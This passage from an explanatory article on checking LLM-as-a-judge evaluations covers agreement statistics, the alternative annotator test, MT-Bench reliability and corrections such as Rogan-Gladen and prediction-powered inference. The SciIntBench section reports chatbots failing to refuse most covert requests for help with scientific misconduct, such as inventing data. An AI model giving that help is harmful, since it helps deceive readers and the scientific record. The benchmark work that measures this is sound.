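of pairs. Its kappa with the customers is only 0.28. But over 1,000 pairs, random variation in the judge's result has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the judge would put the wrong version ahead only about twice in 1,000 such comparisons. Its errors pull the result towards 50% without pushing it past.

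Comparing more pairs of replies makes up for a judge's errors only if those errors don't depend on which system wrote the reply. If the judge scores long replies too highly and the old version of a system writes longer ones than the new version, the errors will favour the old version, and more pairs will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both kinds of agreement on the same data. Five models judged 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous systems. Han and Kim compared rankings with *Kendall's tau*, which takes the number of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs, which is 36 for nine systems.

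| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Tau with the human ranking | Pairs of systems in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Flash-Lite had a poor kappa but still ranked the systems almost as people did. One reason is that each verdict was compared with a single user's vote, and the noise in those votes lowers every judge's kappa. Flash-Lite and Haiku were more consistent than the voters. Samples of 25 of their verdicts reliably identified the preferred system in 22 of the 23 pairs with a clear human preference, while eight pairs required samples of 50 or more human votes.

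But a high tau can't be assumed. Han and Kim predicted, before collecting the verdicts, that the median tau would exceed 0.8, and it was 0.67. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus's verdicts did not converge on the voters' preference for 8 of the 23 pairs, and Luna's did not for 16, as expected when the errors depend on the system. Han and Kim also warn that the small models' better results show only that their verdicts are closer to Arena voters' preferences. The larger models may have been right more often where a voter was careless.

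Tau also gives every pair of systems the same weight, although a team usually wants to identify the best system. If a judge swaps the top two of nine systems and ranks the rest correctly, tau is 0.94 and the team chooses the wrong system. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* reports this objection from Clarke and Dietz, who found that model-based labels did not reliably identify the best search systems. A high tau is also easier to reach when the systems differ widely in quality. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of votes between closely matched models and nearly 100% between very unequal ones. A judge that correctly ranked nine very unequal models may still be unable to tell which of two recent versions of the shop's chatbot is better.

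### People as the yardstick

Kappa and balanced accuracy need a benchmark, which is usually how well two people agree on the same outputs. A scorer can hardly match people more closely than they match each other if their disagreements are random. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge's kappa with an expert was only 0.52 on how a disputed claim was resolved. A second expert, who saw neither the first expert's labels nor the judge's, reached 0.54 with the first. The researchers reasonably conclude that much of the difficulty comes from the distinction itself.

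A weak judge agrees with human reviewers less than they agree with each other. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers agreed with a kappa of 0.82, while the judge reached 0.69 with one and 0.64 with the other. Most of the judge's errors were accepting wrong answers. The paper calls leniency the preferable kind of error for ranking models, but that is true only if the judge is equally lenient towards all of them.

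Small samples often can't show whether an automated judge agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in chatbots, found that its judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, while people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. The second figure comes from 90 pairs of labels, so its margin of error is at least 6 points either way, and the judge could be as reliable as a person or noticeably worse.

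Correlation is a looser test than kappa because it ignores how strict a judge is. A judge that scores every answer one point lower than a person does correlates perfectly with that person but never gives the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges, and 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 of those also had a kappa in line with the 0.80 between human raters.

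Some comparisons make a judge look better than a person when it isn't. Suppose each reviewer gives the right pass/fail label 80% of the time, independently, and so does the judge. Two reviewers then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of replies. A majority of three reviewers is right 89.6% of the time, and the judge agrees with that majority on

0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 74%.

A judge that is exactly as good as each reviewer can agree with the reviewers' majority vote 74% of the time while the reviewers agree with one another only 68% of the time. The judge appears better because the majority vote removes some of the reviewers' noise from the first figure but not the second. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge of social bias with the majority vote of three people and reported a Gwet's AC1 of 0.70, against 0.76 between the people themselves. The judge scored lower even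 with this advantage, so the real gap is probably larger.

The human judgements used as the standard also depend on whom the team asks. The gap that Narayanan found between experts and crowdworkers remained even with a judge model 64 times larger. A team reporting that a judge "agrees with humans" therefore has to specify who those humans were.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a comparison that treats the judge and the people alike and ends in a yes or no. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 labelled items. For the shop, with three reviewers, it would work like this:

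1. Set one reviewer aside. For each reply, check how many of the other two agree with that reviewer, and how many agree with the judge.
2. Calculate the share of replies on which the judge matched the others at least as well as the reviewer did, and the share on which the reviewer matched them at least as well as the judge did. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the reviewer's share, because a person costs more than a judge model. Then test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the result.
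4. Do the same for each of the other reviewers, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the reviewers.

Suppose that on 100 replies the judge matches the other reviewers better than the first reviewer does on 8, worse on 12 and equally well on 80. The judge then does at least as well as the reviewer on 88% of replies, and the reviewer does at least as well as the judge on 92%. With an allowance (ε) of 0.10, the judge has to beat 82%, and the p-value is 0.09, so it doesn't win. With an allowance of 0.15, it has to beat 77%, and the p-value falls to 0.008, so it wins. Because the choice of ε can change the result on the same data, the shop should choose it before looking at them. The allowance is meant to let a judge pass even if it matches the group slightly less well than the people it replaces.

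The *average advantage probability* is the average of the judge's shares over all reviewers. It is the chance that the judge's label is at least as good as that of a randomly chosen reviewer. Calderon and colleagues recommend it for comparing judges over the number of wins, which can take only four values when there are three reviewers.

The study tested six models with four kinds of prompt on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. Adding examples to the prompt generally helped, while asking for step-by-step reasoning or combining several judges did not. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so current ones would probably pass more often. But a team that tries many combinations is more likely to find one that passes by chance, so it should test the one it chooses again on new items.

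Passing the test doesn't guarantee an accurate pass rate. The test ignores the direction of the judge's errors, so a judge that errs as often as a person, but always by accepting bad replies, can pass and still inflate the score. The test can also miss a judge that never catches rare failures. If only 3 of 100 replies are bad and the reviewers agree on all 100, a judge that accepts every reply does worse than the reviewers on only three and passes with an allowance of 0.10. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which the shop would need.

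The original test compares each annotator with others who labelled the same items, which is difficult when many people have each labelled only a few. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the test to that case by checking whether a panel of people and a model agrees about as well as a panel of people alone. Around 100 items are often enough. The paper lists two limits: the test can't detect errors that the model shares with the annotators, and if the annotators hardly agree with each other, passing doesn't show that the labels are meaningful.

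### MT-Bench in 2023 and 21 judges in 2026

The best-known agreement figures come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on pairs of answers. Each vote could be for either answer or a tie. On the first part of each question, the results were:

| | All votes, including ties | Votes without ties |
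|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 and a person** | 66% | 85% |
| **Two people** | 63% | 81% |
| **Expected by chance** | 33% | 50% |

The figure of more than 80% agreement that gave judge models credibility comes from the right-hand column, which leaves out ties. Excluding ties removed 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, including those where GPT-4 changed its choice when the answers swapped places, so the 85% was measured on the easier part of the data.

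GPT-4's lead over people also depends on what their judgements are compared with. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the majority vote 85% of the time, and individual people agreed with it 90% of the time. The figure for people is too high because each person's own vote counted towards the majority. A fair comparison would have excluded that vote, as the alternative annotator test does.

In 2026 *Reliability without Validity* repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. It tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench (pairs of correct and incorrect answers) and RewardBench (pairs of preferred and rejected answers). The tests ran in March and April and produced about 541,000 judgments. All the judges used the same prompt, and the researchers switched off or limited their step-by-step reasoning to make them comparable, so some would probably do better in normal use.

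The judges were hard to tell apart on MT-Bench, where their kappas ranged from 0.376 to 0.511, but on JudgeBench the range was 0.271 to 0.875. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so a judge that predicts people's preferences well may be poor at spotting errors.

The study showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders and measured position bias as the difference between 50% and how often the judge chose the first answer. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen was also the most repeatable judge, with a reliability of 0.992 across repeated runs, so rerunning it would not have revealed the bias. This measure can miss changes that cancel out. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020, but swapping the answers changed its verdict on 18% of pairs.

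The paper's main claim is that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges perform. The judge with the highest kappa on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511, and the paper attributes the gap of 34 points to chance agreement. The arithmetic doesn't support that. For a chance agreement of *c*, the correction lowers a raw agreement *a* by

(1 − *a*) × *c* / (1 − *c*).

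Under the paper's assumption of three labels and a chance agreement of one third, kappa would be about 8 points (0.151 × 0.5) below raw agreement, at 0.77. Even with two labels and a chance agreement of one half, kappa would be 0.70.

The rest of the gap seems to come from the ties. The raw figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa apparently covers all the pairs and all three labels. If so, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to a raw agreement on all pairs of

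1/3 + 0.511 × 2/3 = 0.67.

Including ties lowers the figure from 0.849 to 0.67, and correcting for chance agreement lowers it again to 0.511, so each accounts for about half of the gap. The first two figures are almost the same as GPT-4's 85% and 66% in 2023. For a given number of labels, two labellers with similar habits agree least by chance when all the labels are equally common, so the paper is wrong to explain the smaller gaps on the other two tests by saying that balanced labels raise chance agreement.

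A kappa of 0.51 is also better than it sounds, because the 63% agreement between two people in 2023 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 by the same calculation. The best judges of 2026 seem to agree with the MT-Bench voters about as well as the voters agreed with each other, so the test may not be able to measure much further improvement.

*Reliability without Validity* ends with a five-step protocol for checking a judge:

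- Report kappa next to raw agreement, and treat kappa as the main figure.
- Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
- Repeat the run at least three times and measure how stable the verdicts are.
- Use at least two benchmarks, one about preferences and one about correctness.
- If repeatability exceeds 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

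These checks are sensible and take little effort, but the list doesn't include having the team label its own outputs. Judges' rankings shifted by as many as 15 places between two public tests, so even if a judge did well on both, the shop would know little about how it handles questions on return postage.

### When agreement varies within one test

A single agreement figure can also hide large differences between kinds of output. Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026), in *SciIntBench*, tested whether models refuse to help with scientific misconduct, such as inventing data. They wrote five versions of each request. Four asked for misconduct, some more openly than others, and one asked for honest help. GPT-5.5 judged whether each response complied or refused. To check its judgements, three people independently labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each type of request, and the majority decided each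 label.

| Type of request | All three people agreed | Judge agreed with the majority | Judge's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 79.5% | 87.5% | 0.616 |
| Overt | 92.5% | 93.0% | 0.858 |
| Covert | 77.2% | 77.7% | 0.545 |
| Most covert | 94.0% | 96.5% | 0.910 |
| Benign | 98.0% | 99.0% | 0.870 |

The overall kappa of 0.857 masks the judge's disagreement with people on more than a fifth of the responses to covert requests. It may also be slightly inflated. Together with the overall agreement of 90.8%, it implies a chance agreement of about 0.36, which is too low for two labels. The calculation apparently treated complying with a benign request and complying with a harmful one as different labels, although nobody could confuse them. With only "complied" and "refused" as labels, kappa would be about 0.81.

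The judge did worst where people also disagreed most, and the wording of the requests may explain why. The "most overt" and "covert" requests are often for advice, such as how to write up an unfinished experiment so that it doesn't weaken the paper. A response can mix honest advice with advice that helps to mislead, so people can disagree about whether it complied. The other two kinds of harmful request are for a finished product, such as a table with invented values, so compliance can be judged by checking whether the response contains it.

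On covert requests, the judge and a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with each other 92.4% of the time, but each agreed with the human majority only about 77% of the time, so comparing the two judges would not have exposed their disagreement with humans. The paper's most striking result, that models failed to refuse 71.7% of the most covert requests, comes from the type of harmful request where the judge was most accurate. The 45.4% refusal rate for covert requests is less certain, and agreement figures alone can't show whether it is too high or too low.

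The shop can likewise calculate agreement separately for each kind of question. A judge might be almost perfect on time limits but poor on refunds for damaged goods, where the policy leaves room for interpretation. If 90% of the calibration set concerns time limits, the overall figure will still look excellent. Each kind of question needs enough labels of its own, because a kappa from 20 replies is mostly noise.

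## How can a small human sample correct the scores, and how much labelling does it save?

The shop can use a calibration set to measure how often the scorer is wrong, then use the same labels to correct the pass rate it reports. But 200 labels give only a rough estimate of the scorer's error rates, so the corrected pass rate can be less precise than the plain average of those labels.

### How far off is the raw score?

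In the earlier example from Lee and colleagues, a scorer with a sensitivity (q₁) of 0.9 and a specificity (q₀) of 0.7 reports 60% when the true pass rate (θ) is 50%. That follows from the formula for the expected reported rate:

p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)·(1 − q₀).

Subtracting θ gives the bias, which is the share of false accepts minus the share of false rejects:

p − θ = (1 − θ)·(1 − q₀) − θ·(1 − q₁).

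Here that is 15 points minus 5, or 10. For this scorer the first formula simplifies to the line p = 0.3 + 0.6·θ, so the scorer would pass 30% of the replies from a chatbot that never gave a good one. The slope of 0.6 is Youden's J (q₁ + q₀ − 1), so a true gap of 10 points between two chatbots shows up as 6.

A high agreement rate doesn't rule out a large bias, because a scorer's disagreements with people could all be in the same direction (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*). If a scorer agrees with people on 85% of outputs and the true pass rate is between 15% and 85%, the reported rate could be 15 points too high or 15 too low. If it were too high for the worse of two chatbots and too low for the better one, the scorer could rank them wrongly even if their true pass rates differed by nearly 30 points.

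Dorner and colleagues also describe a case in which raw scores rank models exactly backwards. Suppose a judge model's answers to two-choice questions serve as the answer key, and every model under test correctly answers all the questions that the judge does, plus some others. Each additional correct answer contradicts the key and loses the model a mark, so the best model comes last. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but when the researchers used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, to score ten leading models on that test, the ranking changed substantially.

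### Working backwards to the true rate

If the shop knows the scorer's error rates, it can solve the first formula for θ:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

A reported rate of 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 50%. This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The correction can give impossible answers. If the scorer happened to pass only 25% of replies, the corrected rate would be −8%.

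In practice the shop has only estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and their uncertainty carries over into the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give its variance as

Var(θ̂) = [p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − θ̂)²·q̂₀(1 − q̂₀)/m₀ + θ̂²·q̂₁(1 − q̂₁)/m₁] / (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1)²,

where n is the number of outputs that only the scorer has graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-failed and human-passed outputs in the calibration set. Scoring more outputs shrinks the first term but not the other two, which depend on human labels. Dividing by J² then magnifies all three. With a J of 0.6 the variance is 2.8 times what it would be without that division, and with a J of 0.2 it is 25 times.

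Suppose the shop labels 200 random replies, half of which are good, and has an unlimited number of scored replies. The corrected estimate has a variance of (0.25 × 0.21/100 + 0.25 × 0.09/100)/0.36 = 0.0021, which gives a 95% margin of error of 8.9 points either way. The average of the 200 labels alone has a margin of 6.9 points, so the shop would get a more precise answer by ignoring the scorer.

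Lee and colleagues derive how accurate a scorer must be for this correction to beat the labels alone when the calibration set is large. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. Even at 90%, the correction helps only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%, which excludes many finished products. None of seven judge models met the condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another test, AlpacaEval.

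The correction removed most of the bias. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often each of six models won its Arena comparisons, with a random 10% of the human votes as the calibration set. They repeated this 100 times, and their 95% intervals contained the rate from the human votes in 95% to 99% of the trials. But the average interval was 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

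A team that can choose how many good and bad outputs go into the calibration set can narrow the interval a little. For a chatbot with a true pass rate of 90%, 100 good and 100 bad replies give a margin of 8.9 points. The rule that Lee and colleagues propose would use about 150 good and 50 bad replies, because most of the uncertainty now comes from the sensitivity. This would reduce the margin to 7.5 points.

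### Adjusting the human average instead

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the average of the human labels. It uses the scorer only to estimate whether the labelled outputs happened to be better or worse than the rest.

Say the reviewers label 200 random replies and pass 104, or 52%. The scorer passes 126 of the same replies, or 63%: 96 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones. On 10,000 other replies it passes 60%. The labelled sample therefore looks slightly better than average, and the shop should lower its estimate. The general formula is

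θ̂ = human average in the sample + λ × (scorer's pass rate in the large set − scorer's pass rate in the sample),

where λ is a weight. With a weight of 1, the estimate is 52 + (60 − 63) = 49%. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the scorer is biased. The same bias enters both of the scorer's pass rates and cancels out. A useless scorer that passed everything would contribute 100 − 100 = 0, leaving the human average unchanged.

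The best weight depends on how well the scorer's verdict predicts the human label. With unlimited scored outputs, the best weight is the human pass rate among replies the scorer passed minus the rate among replies it failed. In the sample, these rates are 96/126 = 76% and 8/74 = 11%, so the weight is 0.65 and the estimate is 52 − 0.65 × 3 = 50%.

The shop can get the same answer without the formula. The scorer passes 60% of all replies, and people would pass about 76% of those. It fails the other 40%, and people would pass about 11% of those. People would therefore pass 0.60 × 0.76 + 0.40 × 0.11 = 50% of all replies.

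Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and prove that the version with the best weight, called PPI++, is as precise as possible for pass/fail labels when samples are large. They assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs the team wants to know about.

### Why Rogan-Gladen is less precise

The Rogan-Gladen correction turns out to be the same formula with a different weight. An algebraic argument in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that it adds the scorer's difference to the human average with a weight of 1/J. The methods can therefore go in one table. These are the 95% margins with 200 random labels, unlimited scored outputs, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7:

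| Method | Weight λ | Margin at a true rate of 50% | Margin at a true rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labels alone** | 0 | ±6.9 points | ±4.2 points |
| **Prediction-powered, best weight** | 0.63 at 50%, 0.40 at 90% | ±5.5 | ±3.6 |
| **Prediction-powered, full weight** | 1 | ±6.0 | ±4.7 |
| **Rogan-Gladen** | 1.67 | ±8.9 | ±7.4 |

The scorer's pass rate was 3 points higher in the shop's sample than in the large set. The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the scorer has shrunk a larger difference in true pass rates, so it increases the 3 points to about 5 and gives an estimate of 47%. The right adjustment is smaller than 3 points, because the shop drew both sets at random from the same chatbot's replies and the scorer's chance errors explain part of the difference. The larger adjustment would make sense if the two sets came from different chatbots.

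This also explains why, as Chen and colleagues prove, even the full-weight version is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen. The margin of error grows as the weight moves away from its best value. That value is a difference between two percentages, so it can't exceed 1, whereas Rogan-Gladen's weight, 1/J, is always above 1 for an imperfect scorer that does better than chance. The full weight of 1 is therefore always closer to the best value.

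The last column of the table shows that when a product already works well, with a true rate of 90%, using the scorer at full weight is worse than using the labels alone. If the shop knows the best weight, using it can't do worse than the labels alone. But a weight estimated from 20 labels could be far off, and the usual formulas for the margin also become unreliable with so few. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, offers a method for small samples that resamples the data instead of using those formulas. It also warns that an interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance, so the shop shouldn't keep adding labels until the interval looks narrow enough.

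Rogan-Gladen is still the better choice when the labelled outputs have a different true pass rate from the outputs being scored. Suppose the shop's labels come from an old version of the chatbot with a true pass rate of 50%, and people would pass 80% of the new version's replies. The scorer passes 60% of the old replies and 78% of the new ones. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct rate, (0.78 − 0.30)/0.60 = 80%. The prediction-powered estimate is 50 + (78 − 60) = 68% at full weight, and 61% with the weight calculated from the old replies.

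Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They kept the true pass rate at 50% and varied the calibration set's pass rate from 25% to 75%. The prediction-powered estimate was biased whenever the two rates differed, but the Rogan-Gladen estimate was not. If the shop adds bad replies from customer complaints to its calibration set, the prediction-powered estimate will be biased in the same way unless the shop removes or reweights those replies first. Rogan-Gladen can use them as they are, provided the scorer catches them as often as it catches other bad replies.

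### One correction for two systems

Rogan-Gladen needs only the scorer's error rates, but rates measured on one system can give badly wrong results when applied to another, as James Fiedler shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A judge model read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. The answer key provided the true labels. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's responses and used them to correct both models' scores, as a company might if it had labels for its current model but none for a possible replacement.

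On biology questions, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw scores** | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| **Rogan-Gladen, one correction for both models** | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| **Rogan-Gladen, a separate correction for each** | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
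| **Prediction-powered, separate labels for each** | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's, which was enough to put the wrong model ahead in the raw scores. The shared correction then made the error worse. It subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same J, so it widens the gap between them without changing which model is ahead. J was 0.38 on Qwen's responses, so the gap grew to about 2.6 times its original size.

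The same thing could happen to the shop. Suppose the old chatbot has a true pass rate of 80% and the new one 75%, but the new one writes so fluently that the scorer's specificity on its replies falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The scorer passes 78% of the old replies and 80% of the new ones. Correcting both rates with the scorer's error rates on the old chatbot's replies gives 80% and 83%, which widens the worse chatbot's apparent lead from 2 points to 3.

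Of the four estimates, only the prediction-powered one ranked the better model first. It used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, divided between the two models. It still overestimated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler split the questions into calibration and test sets only once, so an unlucky calibration set may partly explain the error.

Fiedler recommends comparing J for the two models before sharing a correction. In biology, the comparison would have given a clear warning, because J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. On maths questions the warning was much weaker, because the 95% interval for the difference in J included zero. The two models' true scores were 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. The judge's sensitivity and specificity were each only about 6 points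 lower for Gemma than for Qwen, and that difference alone lowered Gemma's corrected score by about 5 points.

Comparing J also requires human labels for both models' replies, which cancels much of the saving from a shared correction. If the shop has to label the new chatbot's replies anyway, it may as well use those labels for a separate prediction-powered estimate.

### Choosing what to label, and constraining the errors

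The shop can get most of the benefit of prediction-powered inference by choosing the replies to label more carefully. Suppose the scorer has passed 60% of all the shop's replies. The shop draws 120 replies from those that passed and 80 from those that failed, instead of drawing 200 at random from the full set. It then averages the human labels in each group and weights the two averages 60 to 40. The result needs no further correction, because the sample has the same share of passed replies as the full set. At a true rate of 50%, the margin is again ±5.5 points.

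Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this idea, known as *stratified sampling*, on existing human labels for three sets of preference judgements and for 19 systems that answer questions with citations. They hid the labels and let each method reveal a quarter of them. Because the automatic scores were finer than pass/fail, the researchers sorted the outputs into ten groups by score. After stratifying, the best correction they tried reduced the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true rate, by only another 1% to 5.3% in the main comparisons. A team could get the same improvement by adding at most about 6% more labels.

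More ambitious plans had mixed results. A team can label more outputs from groups in which people's verdicts vary, since a few labels are enough for a group that people almost always pass. But if it uses the scorer's confidence to find those groups, it may neglect some where the scorer is confident but people's verdicts vary widely. Liu and colleagues also tried splitting the labelling budget into two rounds and using the first to plan the second. This lowered the error for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems but in only one of eight preference set-ups. On the question-answering data, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% to 94% of the time. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most prediction-powered methods for evaluating AI assume that earlier labels don't influence which items people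 label next, although newer ones relax this assumption.

Liu and colleagues found that reducing the error in each system's score didn't always help them pick the best system. A method that improves each score separately can lose part of the advantage of comparing systems on the same questions. For a team that wants one pass rate, they suggest starting with simple stratified sampling and adding refinements only if there is evidence that they help.

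Another approach, *maximum likelihood*, estimates the true pass rate and the scorer's two error rates together by finding the values that make the observed counts most probable. With many labels it is as precise as the best-weighted prediction-powered estimate, but with few labels it can produce implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts the error rates to ranges calculated from the labelled sample, which narrow as labels are added.

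On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the restriction lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, equivalent to having roughly 10% more labels. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and applying the method to each group separately lowered the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. However, the restriction may bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues prove that if a team fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values, the bias remains no matter how many labels the team collects. Their theory doesn't cover ranges calculated from the same labels as the estimate, so the evidence for that version is experimental.

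### What the saving is worth

How many labels a scorer saves depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the human labels. With unlimited scored outputs and the best weight, each human label is worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a scorer. For pass/fail labels,

ρ² = J²·θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p)).

In the example with a true rate of 50%, ρ² is 0.36 × 0.25/0.24 = 0.375, and the gain factor is 1/0.625 = 1.6. The shop's 200 labels are therefore as informative as 320 would be without the scorer. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) states the same result as a rule of thumb that the number of labels needed falls by about ρ² × 100%. The reduction here is 37.5%, so 125 labels with the scorer are as informative as 200 without it.

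A scorer takes longer to pay for itself if the shop keeps buying human labels to correct its results. At the same invented prices of $2 for a human label and $0.01 for an automated one, 200 human labels cost $400. With 2,000 additional scored replies, the shop needs about 130 human labels for the same precision, at a total cost of $281. It saves $119 per run, so a scorer that cost $1,600 to build pays for itself on the 14th run, rather than on the second as estimated earlier. The earlier estimate still applies if the shop trusts the scorer's raw results or corrects them with error rates it has already measured. If it wants an unbiased pass rate for every new version without assuming that the error rates stay the same, it has to keep buying labels.

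### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the judge scores.

The theorem assumes that the human labels and the judge's verdicts are both pass/fail, and that the team has one random sample with both kinds of label and another with only the judge's verdicts. The method must be unbiased whatever the true pass rate and the judge's error rates are, so it can't rely on outside knowledge of them. The theorem also assumes that the judge agrees with people on at least half of the outputs, but on no larger a share than the model's true pass rate. Dorner and colleagues use this upper limit to express the idea that the judge is no more accurate than the model, a natural comparison when judging an answer is about as hard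 as producing one.

The proof has two parts. The first uses the *Cramér-Rao bound*, a standard result that gives the minimum variance of any unbiased estimate. The problem has three unknowns: the true pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Dorner and colleagues used computer algebra to calculate the minimum variance for the pass rate and found that it equals the variance of the best-weighted prediction-powered estimate. So no unbiased method can have a gain factor above 1/(1 − ρ²).

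The second part shows that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with people no more often than the model passes. The full proof checks every combination of error rates that could give the highest correlation, but an example shows why the limit is two. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 bad replies in 1,000. A judge that is no more accurate than the chatbot makes at least 50 mistakes. The most useful judge of this kind catches all 50 bad replies and wrongly rejects 50 good ones. Every reply it passes is good, but the shop can only guess which 50 of the 100 rejected replies are bad.

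Without the judge, the variance of a single label is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. With the judge, only the rejected tenth of replies remains uncertain, so the variance is 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025. The ratio of the two variances is 1.9, and it gets closer to 2 but never reaches it if the chatbot and the judge both improve.

The theorem doesn't cover the running example at a true pass rate of 50%, because the scorer agrees with people on 80% of replies, well above that rate. The gain is still only 1.6. At a true pass rate of 90%, the same scorer agrees with people on 88% of replies, just below that rate, so the theorem applies, and the gain is 1.3.

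A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any saving in human labels. If a shop's chatbot has a true pass rate of 95% and a program passes 95% of its replies at random, the program's labels agree with the human labels on 90.5% of replies. The program's pass rate is also correct on average. But its labels are uncorrelated with the human labels, so the shop would need as many human labels to confirm that pass rate as it would need without the program.

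### Savings in practice

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gains on three public tests, using the measured correlations and assuming unlimited scored outputs. On MMLU, the gain was usually well below two, and it exceeded two only when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, the gain from GPT-4's judgements came close to two for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the gain was below two even when the strongest model tested judged the weakest.

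Earlier studies of prediction-powered evaluation also found limited gains. Dorner and colleagues report that these rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%. In 2018, Chaganty, Mussman and Liang found a gain of only about 10% using automatic measures that predate judge models.

The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and current judges would save much more labelling on the same outputs. The theorem still applies to newer models because it depends on how good the judge is relative to the model being judged. A company testing its newest model often has no clearly better judge.

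### When a scorer can save more than half

The limit rises if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. Dorner and colleagues show that for a model with a pass rate of at least 50%, the limit on the gain is 2/ε when the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model. If a chatbot fails on 10% of replies and the judge is wrong on 2%, ε is 0.2 and the limit is ten. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Writing a good reply about a delayed refund takes some skill, but a judge with the order record in its prompt can easily check whether the refund went through. The limit may also be higher when a much stronger judge scores a cheap model.

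Using the judge's probabilities instead of its pass/fail verdicts also helps. When Llama 3.1 405B judged MMLU answers this way, the gain rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, although that model was only 5% less accurate than the judge, and stayed below two for Claude 3.5, a stronger model. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for probabilities, but the proof covers only prediction-powered estimates, so some other method might do better.

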